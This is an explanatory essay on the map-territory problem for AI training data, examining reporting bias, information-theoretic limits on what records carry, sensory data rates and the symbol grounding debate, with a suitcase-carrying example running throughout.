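# Can recorded experience carry the content of lived experience? The map-territory problem for AI training data

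## What is the argument that records cannot carry experience?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from records that people have made, such as books, web pages, photographs, films and computer code. The map-territory problem for AI training data is the question of how much human experience these records contain, and so how much of it a system can learn from them. Critics argue that records leave out something important, and that a machine trained only on records therefore lacks an understanding that people use to make judgements. Recorded experience here means any lasting trace of events that a system can learn from, such as a diary or the log of a robot's motors. Lived experience is what a creature with a body perceives, feels and does at first hand, including the consequences it bears.

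A woman carrying a heavy suitcase up two flights of stairs could be recorded in a caption, a photograph or a video. The caption "A woman carries a heavy suitcase upstairs" includes the agent, act, object and direction, but only a rough idea of the weight. A photograph adds the size of the case, the steepness of the stairs and the lean of her body away from the weight, but it captures a single instant, so a viewer can't tell whether she has just started or is about to give up. A video adds order and timing, showing her stop on the landing, change hands, bump the case against a step and breathe harder near the top. The woman herself feels the handle press into her fingers and the case begin to swing, and she corrects her balance before an onlooker would see any wobble. She worries about falling. Her shoulder aches the next morning, and she packs less for her next trip.

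These four do not form a series in which each contains everything in the one before. The woman does not see her own lean, may never notice the colour of the carpet, and does not know what the case weighs. The tag from the airline's scale, which gives 23 kilograms, is also a record, and it contains a fact that her experience lacks.

### The map and the territory

The critics' slogan, "the map is not the territory", comes from Alfred Korzybski (1879–1950), a Polish engineer who settled in the United States and developed a theory of language and thought called general semantics. The map-history blog Mapping as Process, in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), transcribes the original passages from a lecture of December 1931 and from his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). Korzybski used the example of a journey. Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east, so a traveller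 whose map puts Paris in the middle will go astray. A correct map puts Dresden in the middle. A map is not the territory, he wrote, but a correct one "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". By structure he meant relations, such as order.

People now rarely quote the second half of that sentence. Mapping as Process traces the change to S. I. Hayakawa, the English professor who popularised general semantics. His 1939 restatement added that a map does not represent all of a territory, and it omitted the condition about similar structure. The omission matters a good deal for AI, because Hayakawa's wording implies only that a record is less than its object, while Korzybski's also raises the question of which relations the record preserves. That question may favour the machine, since millions of captions could preserve many of the relations between suitcases,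 stairs and tired arms.

Korzybski used "abstraction" to mean selecting some details and leaving out others, and he thought it began well before language. *Abstraction*, a course reading on general semantics from Canvas, describes his levels. The lowest level is the event, which is everything that is going on, down to the electrons. The senses pick out an object from the event but miss most of its characteristics, and a label keeps even fewer. He gave the example of a spinning fan, which looks like a solid disk because the nervous system blends the blades together. The forum post *Consciousness of abstraction* similarly distinguishes the sensation from the thing, and the perception from the sensation.

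So lived experience is itself partly a map. A camera with a fast shutter will even catch the separate blades that the eye cannot. Critics who point out that records leave out detail must therefore also claim that recording an experience loses something important that the experience had kept.

Much of what a map omits does not matter, and leaving it out makes the map usable. The mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who published a very similar map comparison in 1933, observed that no map charts every pebble, and that a road map and a geological map are each useless for the other's purpose. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, makes the same case about science in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, amount n and temperature T (R is a constant), while ignoring the position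 and velocity of every molecule. LeCun thinks intelligence is rooted in keeping what helps prediction and dropping what nobody can predict.

In another of Bell's examples, a careless cartographer omits a precipice that crosses the highway, and a driver who trusts the map at night breaks his neck. Unlike the physicist with the gas law, who chose what to ignore and can go back and measure more, the driver inherited someone else's omission and has no way of knowing about it. A model trained on records likewise inherits the omissions of the people who made them, and can't detect those omissions unless it can work out the missing part from the rest.

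### How developers train the models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text. According to an account in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the network works through billions of words from the internet and learns to list the most probable next words. For example, if the text so far is "She dragged the suitcase up the", the network might give "stairs" a probability of 0.5. If the real text continues with "stairs", the training program computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the error would be only about 0.11. The program then shifts the parameters slightly so that "stairs" would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this across the whole collection of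 text, without any contact with the objects the text describes.

Developers usually then train the model further on feedback. People score its answers to sample questions, a second network learns to predict their scores, and developers use those predictions to push the model towards answers that people rate highly. LeCun and Manyika note that when the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, the system can run or check it without human help. No person had written down the result beforehand, so even a text model may learn a little from the results of its own actions.

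Multimodal models learn from text together with images, sound or video. LeCun describes one common method, which cuts each image into small squares, converts each square into a list of numbers in the same format used for words, and feeds everything to one large network. The network can then learn that certain image patches go with the word "stairs". LeCun thinks this works poorly for predicting video, because footage is full of detail that nobody could predict pixel by pixel. His own approach also learns from footage, but the network learns a simplified description of the scene and makes its predictions within that description.

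### The argument, step by step

Among the fullest recent statements of the critics' case is that of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide judgement into seven stages, from taking in information to weighing values, and find a break between people and language models at every one. Other writers defend only parts of the case. Put together, it runs:

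1. *Selection.* Recording selects some features of an event and transforms the ones it keeps.
2. *Loss.* Some of what recording loses belongs to embodied experience, the kind that depends on having a body that senses, moves and needs things.
3. *Access.* A system trained on records has no other access to the world.
4. *Reliance.* Human judgement relies on what recording loses.
5. *Conclusion.* Such a system therefore lacks the understanding that judgement needs.

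Judgement means deciding what to believe or do in a particular case where no rule settles the answer. An example is deciding whether one's seventy-year-old father can manage that suitcase.

Hardly anyone disputes Selection. In support of Loss, Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a language model's input is "stripped of nearly every feature that gives human perception its world-directed richness", with no gesture, tone or shared situation. They give the example of a threat, "say that again and see what happens". A model reading a transcript may take this as neutral, while a person in the room would hear the tension in the voice. But somebody who had only the transcript would probably recognise the threat anyway. The example shows that transcripts lose tone, but not that models get less out of a transcript than people do. For that, the paper cites findings that models still typically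 fall below human levels at recognising sarcasm and emotional tone in text.

Access has a formal version. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a diagram in which an arrow, x: H → W, stands for the experience that connects humans to the world, and observes that the language model's pathway never includes that arrow. What the model picks up is "patterns in how humans describe patterns". As a description of the route this is right. But the people who wrote the text did have the experience, and what they wrote depends on what they met. The chain runs from the suitcase to the woman to the caption to the model. A missing arrow tells us how the information arrives and leaves open how much of it does. (Whether symbols connected only to other symbols can mean anything at all is a further puzzle, the symbol grounding problem.)

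Pictures and sound complicate Access, since a camera can record an event without anyone putting it into words. Quattrociocchi and colleagues still call the perception of multimodal models "derivative", because the models receive ready-made numerical codes and do not explore anything with a body. The essay *Embodied AI* is more hopeful and considers whether online video archives could give a machine the beginnings of a world. The premise as worded covers only training on records, which is the dominant method, and does not apply to a robot that learns by moving about.

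Quattrociocchi and colleagues support Reliance by describing how emotion, goals and personal stakes shape human judgement. People lose relationships and livelihoods through their mistakes, while a model loses nothing. This may be true, but describing how people judge does not show that good judgement is impossible by any other means.

Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. The model might infer what the recording dropped from what it kept, much as a viewer guesses the weight of the case from the woman's lean. Such inference has a mathematical limit, but anyone making the argument needs to show that the limit prevents the model from inferring what it needs in the cases that matter. The model might also reach an equally good judgement without the missing material.

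### Facts, skill and what it is like

The argument also fails, less obviously, if "what recording loses" means different things in Loss and in Reliance. An experience can teach several kinds of things. From her climb, the woman may learn facts, such as that the case bangs against the steps and that the second flight is harder than the first. She may gain the skill of getting a heavy case upstairs without falling. She also learns what the strain is like.

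Browning and LeCun (2022), in *AI and the limits of language*, draw a similar distinction between reading a musical score, hearing a recording, and being able to play the piece. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land. Such people can describe the wind and the waves but have no feel for steering the boat. The comparison implies that language models do have the facts, though they lack the skill.

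In the example of the father and the suitcase, if no record conveys the feel of the strain, then part of embodied experience is lost. But if a sound answer depends on his bad knee, the 23 kilograms and the number of steps, then judgement doesn't rely on the part that is lost. A critic therefore has to say which kind of content is missing and refer to that same kind throughout the argument.

### How strong is the conclusion?

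The boldest version of the argument holds that records cannot, even in principle, supply the missing understanding. Browning and LeCun make this claim about language alone, asserting that a system trained only on words will never come near human intelligence, however long it trains. They argue that every form of representation compresses, and that language loses irregular shapes, the motion of objects and the fine movements needed to surf a wave. Some of their examples are out of date. They wrote that such systems could explain long division but not do it, and could keep track of only about a paragraph. Those limits described the models of 2022, so they are not good evidence for a claim about what is impossible in principle.

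A more modest version of the argument is that present data is unlikely to produce the understanding. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, says that video of people at work does not give the detailed motions they perform. The same article reports LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models train on. That ratio measures quantity, and LeCun himself says intelligence discards most of the detail, so the ratio is a weak guide to how much the child has learned that the model could not. The article also describes remedies. Robots practice in simulators, and engineers steer robot arms by remote control and log the movements as examples. If these logs, which are themselves records, close the gap, then the problem was with the particular records developers had.

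The mildest version of the argument holds that machines can come to judge as well as people do, but in a different way. Part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' thesis fits this version, though they would not call it mild. They maintain that a model's judgment differs from people's even when its answers are accurate, and that scale will not remove the difference. Because this claim allows for accurate answers, no test score could refute it, and it gives no reason to expect the model's advice about the suitcase to be bad. Critics also disagree about what a remedy would have to include. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that symbols need a connection to things that does not run only through other symbols, but that a body is not needed to supply it.

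LeCun's position shows how much these versions of the argument differ. He co-wrote the claim that language alone will never be enough, but he also tells Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain, and he has long put his hopes in learning from video. These views are consistent because video is also recorded experience, and he rejects text as a sufficient source without rejecting records in general.

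Three kinds of content and three strengths make nine claims, and what supports one seldom supports another. A robot's failure to fold an inside-out T-shirt is evidence that skill is hard to get from present data, but not that a model cannot know the facts about T-shirts. If a philosopher proved that no description can convey the feel of strain, the father might still get good advice from a machine. If a model answered every question about suitcases correctly, that would refute the claim that records cannot convey the facts, but it would not affect the claim about feeling.

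The premises also call for different evidence, from information theory in one case and from studies of expert decisions in another.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Selection | What does a recording leave out, and can anyone recover it? |
| Loss | Is there knowledge that only living through something gives? What do people understand of experiences they have never had? What do they learn by doing that they do not learn by reading or watching? |
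| Access | Can a system that has only words grasp what they mean? How much sensory and bodily knowledge do AI models recover from text and pictures? Can a system learn from records what acting in the world teaches? |
| Reliance | Does good judgement need what records leave out? |
| Conclusion | Which of the nine claims do the arguments and the evidence support? |

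## What does a recording leave out, and can it be recovered?

Hardly anyone disputes that recordings leave things out, so the debate is about whether a learner can infer what is missing from what was kept. That depends on why it was left out. A caption about the woman and her suitcase omits the smell of the stairwell because English has few words for smells, and it omits the solidity of the stairs because every reader takes that for granted. A learner can recover the solidity much more easily than the smell.

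### How records lose things

Cameras and microphones capture light and sound. No equally common device captures touch, smell, balance or inner bodily states such as nausea, so people usually have only words to record these. Some languages describe them better than others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a comparison of 20 languages in which Malay speakers found shapes easiest to name and smells hardest, while speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, showed the reverse. Smells were hardest to name in most of the languages. But speakers of Jahai, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for odours and name odours as consistently as colours. English speakers resort to naming the source, so part of their difficulty in describing smells comes from English rather than from language in general.

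Touch is harder to put into words in useful detail. Scientific American gives the example of finding one shirt in a crammed gym bag by feel. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive units, according to Xie and Alanwar. A video of the search would show the forearm and the bag, but not what the hand feels.

Recordings lose detail even for the senses that devices can capture. CD-quality sound delivers 705,600 bits per second per ear. Telephone systems cut this to between 4,750 and 23,850, and callers still understand each other. A transcript removes much more, including the speaker's identity and tone of voice. Some of this loss happens after the recording. Certain speech models convert sound into codes that keep little information about who is talking, but the original audio file still has it, so developers can fix this without recording anything new.

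Image compression shows what happens when a program tries to restore lost detail. Engineers can now reduce an image to a caption plus a little extra data, from which an image generator draws a realistic picture. This can take as little as 0.003 bits per pixel, or about 3,000 bits for a million-pixel picture, which is less than the text of this paragraph. That is too little to preserve the pattern of the stair carpet, so the generator fills in a likely one. Its guess will often be right for ordinary stairs and will be wrong for unusual ones, but the picture looks equally convincing in both cases.

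A recording also leaves out what the recorder chooses not to record. Scientists writing up their research turn a branching search into a straight story and leave out the experiments that failed. They have this material, but the format of the research paper has no place for it. Xie and Alanwar report a test of an alternative, a package that keeps the whole search and the raw evidence. It raised accuracy at answering questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%, and the rate of successful reproduction on one set of tasks from 57.4% to 64.4%.

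Finally, a recording seldom contains the reasons for an action. The video shows the woman changing hands on the landing, but not whether she did it because her fingers hurt or because she wanted to be nearer the rail, and a machine that learns by copying her may need that information. The video also doesn't show what is inside the case. *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) makes this point about images in general, which show outer surfaces and leave interiors hidden.

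### Things too obvious to mention

People rarely state what their audience already knows, so how often they record something is a poor guide to how often it happens. This mismatch is known as reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by counting phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People wrote about being late 15 times as often as about being on time, and mentioned somebody's eyes nearly 400 times as often as somebody's spleen. A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that murder is more common than breathing and that very few people have spleens.

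For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official statistics. The United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The web text contained 1.7 million mentions of car crashes and 600,000 of plane crashes, or about 0.4 mentions per car crash and 7,300 per plane crash. These rates are rough because the text was not limited to American crashes from one year, but they differ by a factor of about 18,000, so a large gap would remain even if they were far off.

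Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the rule that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They also point to readers' interests. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but not the number of chipmunks killed, because few readers want to know it.

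But the same rule gives the learner a way to recover what was left out, because people do mention exceptions, and an exception implies a norm. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two. Gordon and Van Durme recommended that programs look for sentences like these instead of counting plain assertions.

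They also listed knowledge that they thought nobody states, such as that solid objects tend to keep their shape and that a person can't grab something out of reach. They suggested that people are born with such knowledge or pick it up by handling things before they can talk. But a fact that nobody states can still shape what people write, so these examples may support the critics less than it seems. In many stories, for instance, someone fetches a chair to reach a high shelf, and stories almost never describe a suitcase carrying a woman upstairs. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models distinguished impossible events from possible ones well but had more trouble distinguishing unlikely events from likely ones. It suggests this is because text hardly ever describes impossible events but describes unlikely ones far too often. If so, the near-absence of impossible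 events from text helped the models, while the frequent descriptions of unlikely events misled them.

People who have lived in the world make similar mistakes. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and exaggerated some particular causes regardless of how common they were. Few of them can have seen many deaths, so they presumably relied on reports too.

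### The colour of a banana

Researchers have studied reporting bias most closely with colours, which people know from sight and seldom bother to state. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They compared the answers with Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". In the books, a colour word precedes about 20% of mentions of things that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars, but under 6% of mentions of things with one usual colour, such as carrots.

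Paik and colleagues tested text-only language models of the time, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For the objects with one usual colour, the best version of each type of model named that colour between 34% and 43% of the time. Picking the colour that occurs most often beside the object's name in the books is correct 44% of the time. The models' rankings of colours were also closer to those in the books than to human answers. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits" training on text alone, and found that models also trained on pictures were less affected by it.

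Much larger text models soon overcame that limit. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested them on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). After five worked examples, the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, scored 20%, 32%, 54% and 82% on objects with one usual colour, and Google's largest PaLM model scored 81%. The test was stricter than the earlier one because Liu and colleagues used a single wording of the question, while Paik and colleagues had credited each model with its best wording for each object. As GPT-3 grew, its agreement with the word counts in the books rose and then levelled off, while its agreement with human answers kept rising.

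It is less clear how the larger models did it. Liu and colleagues point out that the word counts cover only phrases of two or three words, and a longer passage may well state that bananas are yellow. The models may also have learned that "most bananas" differs from "this banana". Either way, the books contained the information about the colour of bananas in a form that counting short phrases could not detect.

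*Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) reports a related problem in some models. In one test, models had to identify the direction of a colour cast in an image from four options. Two small models from the Qwen family kept answering "warm" and scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. Five others, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 92% and 100%. The habit may come from the surplus of words for warm colours in text. But the two models that failed also use the fewest parameters for each piece of input, so their size may be the cause.

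### When scale does not help

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about models that learn from captioned pictures. They looked for four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what came before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that in LAION, a collection of some two billion captioned images from the web, only 0.1% of captions really express a spatial relation and 0.2% a temporal one. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

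Models trained to match these images with their captions scored between 26% and 31% at choosing the right spatial description from four, barely above chance. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions trained with different amounts of data and computation, and the larger ones were no better at this. More computation improved counting, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more.

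Kamath and colleagues argue that scale helped with bananas and not here because colours transfer easily from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, but a picture of something "before a game" looks nothing like a picture of something "before an exam". That is plausible, but the two studies also tested different kinds of model, whose training rewarded different things. A model trained only to match pictures to captions can usually match a picture of a cat and a dog without representing which animal is on the left. Some models do well, including OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which scored 98% on spatial relations, 97% on before and after, 88% on counting and 65% on negation, where people scored 100%. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from size or from better captions.

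A photograph of six cats captioned "my cats!" shows how many cats there are, but the caption doesn't connect the word "six" to the picture. Kamath and colleagues showed that people can easily supply such connections when asked. They had annotators describe the same 100 images under different instructions. With the instructions from an older dataset, 2 captions in 100 used negation and 2 mentioned before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions without asking for anything specific mostly produced more of what people already mentioned.

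Better captions are only a partial fix. Kamath and colleagues gave an existing model extra training on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data instead raised the score to 50.7%.

### What no learner can recover

Information theory limits how much any method can recover from a recording. The limit is stated in terms of mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a suitcase is equally likely to be heavy or light, a record that always reveals which it is carries one bit about the weight, while a record unrelated to the weight carries zero.

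Let W be the state of the world, R the record and M the model that developers train on R. Suppose the model depends on the world only through the record, which is the premise called Access in mathematical form. Then the data-processing inequality holds:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;R)

The model cannot contain more information about the world than the record does. Developers computed the model from the record, so anyone who already has the record learns nothing more about the world by looking at the model. The record and model together therefore carry exactly as much information about the world as the record alone, I(W;R). Together they must also carry at least as much as the model alone, I(W;M), so I(W;M) can't be larger than I(W;R).

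If the records contain nothing about the weight of a certain suitcase, neither a larger network nor longer training will reveal it. A model can still produce a confident answer, but it will be no more reliable than a guess based on what suitcases usually weigh.

Critics can't conclude much more than that from the inequality. It gives no value for I(W;R), which may be large. It covers the whole collection of records, including the scores people give to a model's answers, so a model may contain a great deal of information that no single author had. It also sets only an upper limit, and the models that could not count cats were well below it, since the cats were in the pictures. If the system has another source of information, such as a robot arm or a program whose output it can check, the inequality applies in this form only if R includes the results.

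The inequality also applies to people. What a person learns about the world during her life comes through her senses, so it can't exceed what her nerves deliver. A critic who appeals to the inequality therefore has to compare the limit set by the records with the limit set by the senses for the particular thing in question.

### Ten captions and a suitcase

A worked example shows how much information an incomplete record can carry. Suppose a suitcase is equally likely to be heavy or light, and a caption writer mentions its weight with probability 0.2 if it is heavy and never if it is light.

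A single caption mentions the weight one time in ten, and then we know whether the case is heavy. The other nine times, the probability that it is heavy drops only from 0.5 to 0.44, which leaves 0.99 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89 bit, so the caption carries about 0.11 of the original 1 bit.

If ten people write captions independently and the case is heavy, the chance that none of them mentions its weight is 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. Across heavy and light cases together, there is a 55% chance that no caption mentions weight. The probability that the case is heavy is then just under 0.10, which leaves 0.46 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty that remains is 0.55 × 0.46, about 0.25 bit, so the ten captions carry about 0.75 bit, most of the information about the weight, even though each writer leaves out the weight of a heavy case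 four times out of five.

The writers have to be independent. If nine of them copy the first, the ten captions carry 0.11 bit, the same as one. Much of the web consists of copies, so the number of documents overstates how much information they contain.

Suppose next that the handle is either smooth or sticky, that nobody ever mentions handles, and that the handle affects nothing else anyone writes. Each possible caption is then equally probable in both cases. One caption carries zero bits about the handle, and so do a million. Such complete isolation is rare, though. A sticky handle might make the woman wipe her hand on her coat, and someone might write that down. For a fact to be beyond recovery, it has to leave no trace in anything that anybody records, and to show this a critic must look at more than the absence of the word "sticky". (Whether the feel of a sticky handle is a fact of this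 sort at all is something the calculation can't decide, because it has to start from a list of possible states.)

A caption that doesn't mention weight is informative only if the learner has an accurate estimate of how often people mention it. If a learner assumes that people mention that a case is heavy 90% of the time, one silent caption will lead it to put the probability of a heavy case at 9%, when the correct figure is 44%. A learner that ignores silence makes the opposite mistake. After ten silent captions, it still puts the probability at 50%, when the correct figure is 10%.

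A learner can't work out how often people mention that a suitcase is heavy if it has only one caption for each suitcase, however many suitcases there are. Suppose 10% of captions mention weight. Half the suitcases might be heavy, with people mentioning the weight of one heavy suitcase in five. It's also possible that all of them are heavy and people mention one in ten, or that only a tenth are heavy and people always mention it. Two independent captions for each suitcase would distinguish these possibilities, because both captions would mention weight 2% of the time under the first possibility, 1% under the second and 10% under the third. Airline weight tags would also distinguish them. Several records of the same event can therefore teach a learner how to interpret what a record leaves out, which records of separate events can't do, however many there are.

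### The eye and the library

Some critics argue from the quantity of information instead. Speech does carry information slowly. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found a rate of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, and 5 bits is enough to pick out one of 32 possible syllables. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, at about eight syllables per second rather than five, so the amount of information per second is nearly the same.

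The eye transmits information much faster than speech does. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from the output cells of guinea pig retinas and estimated that a whole retina sends about 875,000 bits per second down the optic nerve. Scaling this up to the million or so output cells of a human retina gives roughly ten million bits per second, about 250,000 times the rate of speech.

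The usual figures for the other senses are rough and date from the 1980s: a million bits per second for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. Xie and Alanwar note that nobody has produced a modern total for touch. By these figures, the senses that cameras and microphones miss carry about a tenth as much information as sight and hearing, excluding balance and inner bodily states.

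LeCun's fifty-to-one ratio between a four-year-old's visual input and a language model's text rests on a much higher rate for the eye. Xie and Alanwar give his total for the child as about 10¹⁵ bytes, which puts the text at about 2 × 10¹³. A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours by that age, or 58 million seconds. Dividing one by the other gives about 17 million bytes, or 140 million bits, per second. That is fourteen times the estimate by Koch and colleagues. With their ten million bits per second, the child has taken in about 7 × 10¹³ bytes, and the ratio drops from fifty to less than four. (Counting both eyes would double it, although they see nearly the same scene.)

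Other published rates give much higher and much lower ratios. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes a calculation by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who start from the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye and get 1.6 billion bits per second. *The restless brain* gives rates for three successive points on the way from the eye to the brain. The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 hours.

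| Where the rate applies | Bits per second | Child's total in bytes | Multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 3,600 |
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 580 |
| Rate implied by LeCun's total | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Output of one retina (Koch and colleagues) | 10⁷ | 7 × 10¹³ | 3.6 |
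| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² | 0.36 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.004 |

So the child has seen either thousands of times more data than the model has read or a small fraction of it, depending on where along the visual pathway one measures. The estimate for text is also imprecise. LeCun's figure for language is nearly 12 bytes, or about 96 bits, per second, compared with the 39 bits that Coupé and colleagues measured for speech, because stored text contains a good deal of repetition. Correcting for that would make every ratio two or three times larger. In language alone, though, a person takes in far less than the model. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training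 text.

The number of bits in a recording does not measure how much useful information it contains. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* explains that the standard measure of information rate treats all parts of a signal alike, whatever features they represent. In a video of a woman carrying a suitcase upstairs, the flicker of a faulty lamp counts as much as her losing her balance. The video may run to millions of bits per second without showing whether the suitcase is heavy or light, which is at most one bit of information. The airline's tag gives the weight in two digits.

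People deliberately use very little of the information their senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, averaged over activities such as typing and solving a Rubik's cube. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, as reported by Xie and Alanwar, object that this holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. If they are right, the large amount of information that the senses provide beyond text matters most for skills, such as keeping one's balance while carrying a heavy case on the stairs, and much less for facts that a person could state.

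## Can a system that has only words grasp what they mean?

The calculation about captions assumed that the learner knows what "heavy" means. A system that has only text must also learn what words mean from text, and some critics hold that no amount of text can teach it this. If they are right, such a system can't learn even plain facts about suitcases, because nothing connects its sentences to suitcases. Specialists have long disagreed about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. About half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

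### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese characters. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the hardest version, in which the learner has to learn Chinese as a first language. An English speaker might make some progress by guessing that the dictionary has entries for water, mothers and the number two, but someone with no language and no experience of the world would have no basis for such guesses.

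Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room answering written questions in Chinese. The man follows a rulebook and understands no Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle meant his criticism to cover neural networks, while Harnad had in mind only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Later writers have extended Harnad's problem to language models, which are neural networks.

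Harnad thought the problem could be solved by building the vocabulary up from the senses. The system would first need iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the sense organs and let it compare one sight or sound with another. It would also need categorical representations, which are innate or learned detectors for the features that members of a category share and other things lack. The names of those categories are the elementary symbols, and the system can define further symbols by combining them. A child who has learned "box", "handle", "clothes" and "carry" by seeing and handling things can be told that a suitcase is a box with a handle for carrying clothes, and will probably recognise the first one she sees. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad wanted to join two kinds of machine because he thought a neural network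 could link names to objects but not combine the names systematically, while a program working by explicit rules could combine symbols but not link them to objects.

Under this solution, only the elementary vocabulary has to come through the senses, and a learner can get the rest from definitions. It also suggests that a camera might be enough to ground the elementary words. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports that Searle would have disagreed. He thought that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the man in the room as further symbols to process. But the brain receives only nerve impulses, so anyone who uses this argument against multimodal models has to explain what the brain does with its impulses that a machine could not do with its numbers.

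### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller apply the problem to language models with a story about an octopus. They distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across. In their account, to understand an expression is to recover that intent.

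Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

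Small talk goes well, since a reply about the day's events only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and couldn't build the device, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A described her projects, so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes that somebody means something by an English sentence. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail at this point, because a useful answer requires mapping words to real things. When they tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

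That reply is weak evidence about what is impossible in principle, and Bender and Koller's case doesn't depend on it. They argue that the intents are missing from the training data, so more data of the same kind can't help. They illustrate this with two simpler tests, which they call patently unfair, and they say the unfairness is the point. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs, has to execute a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

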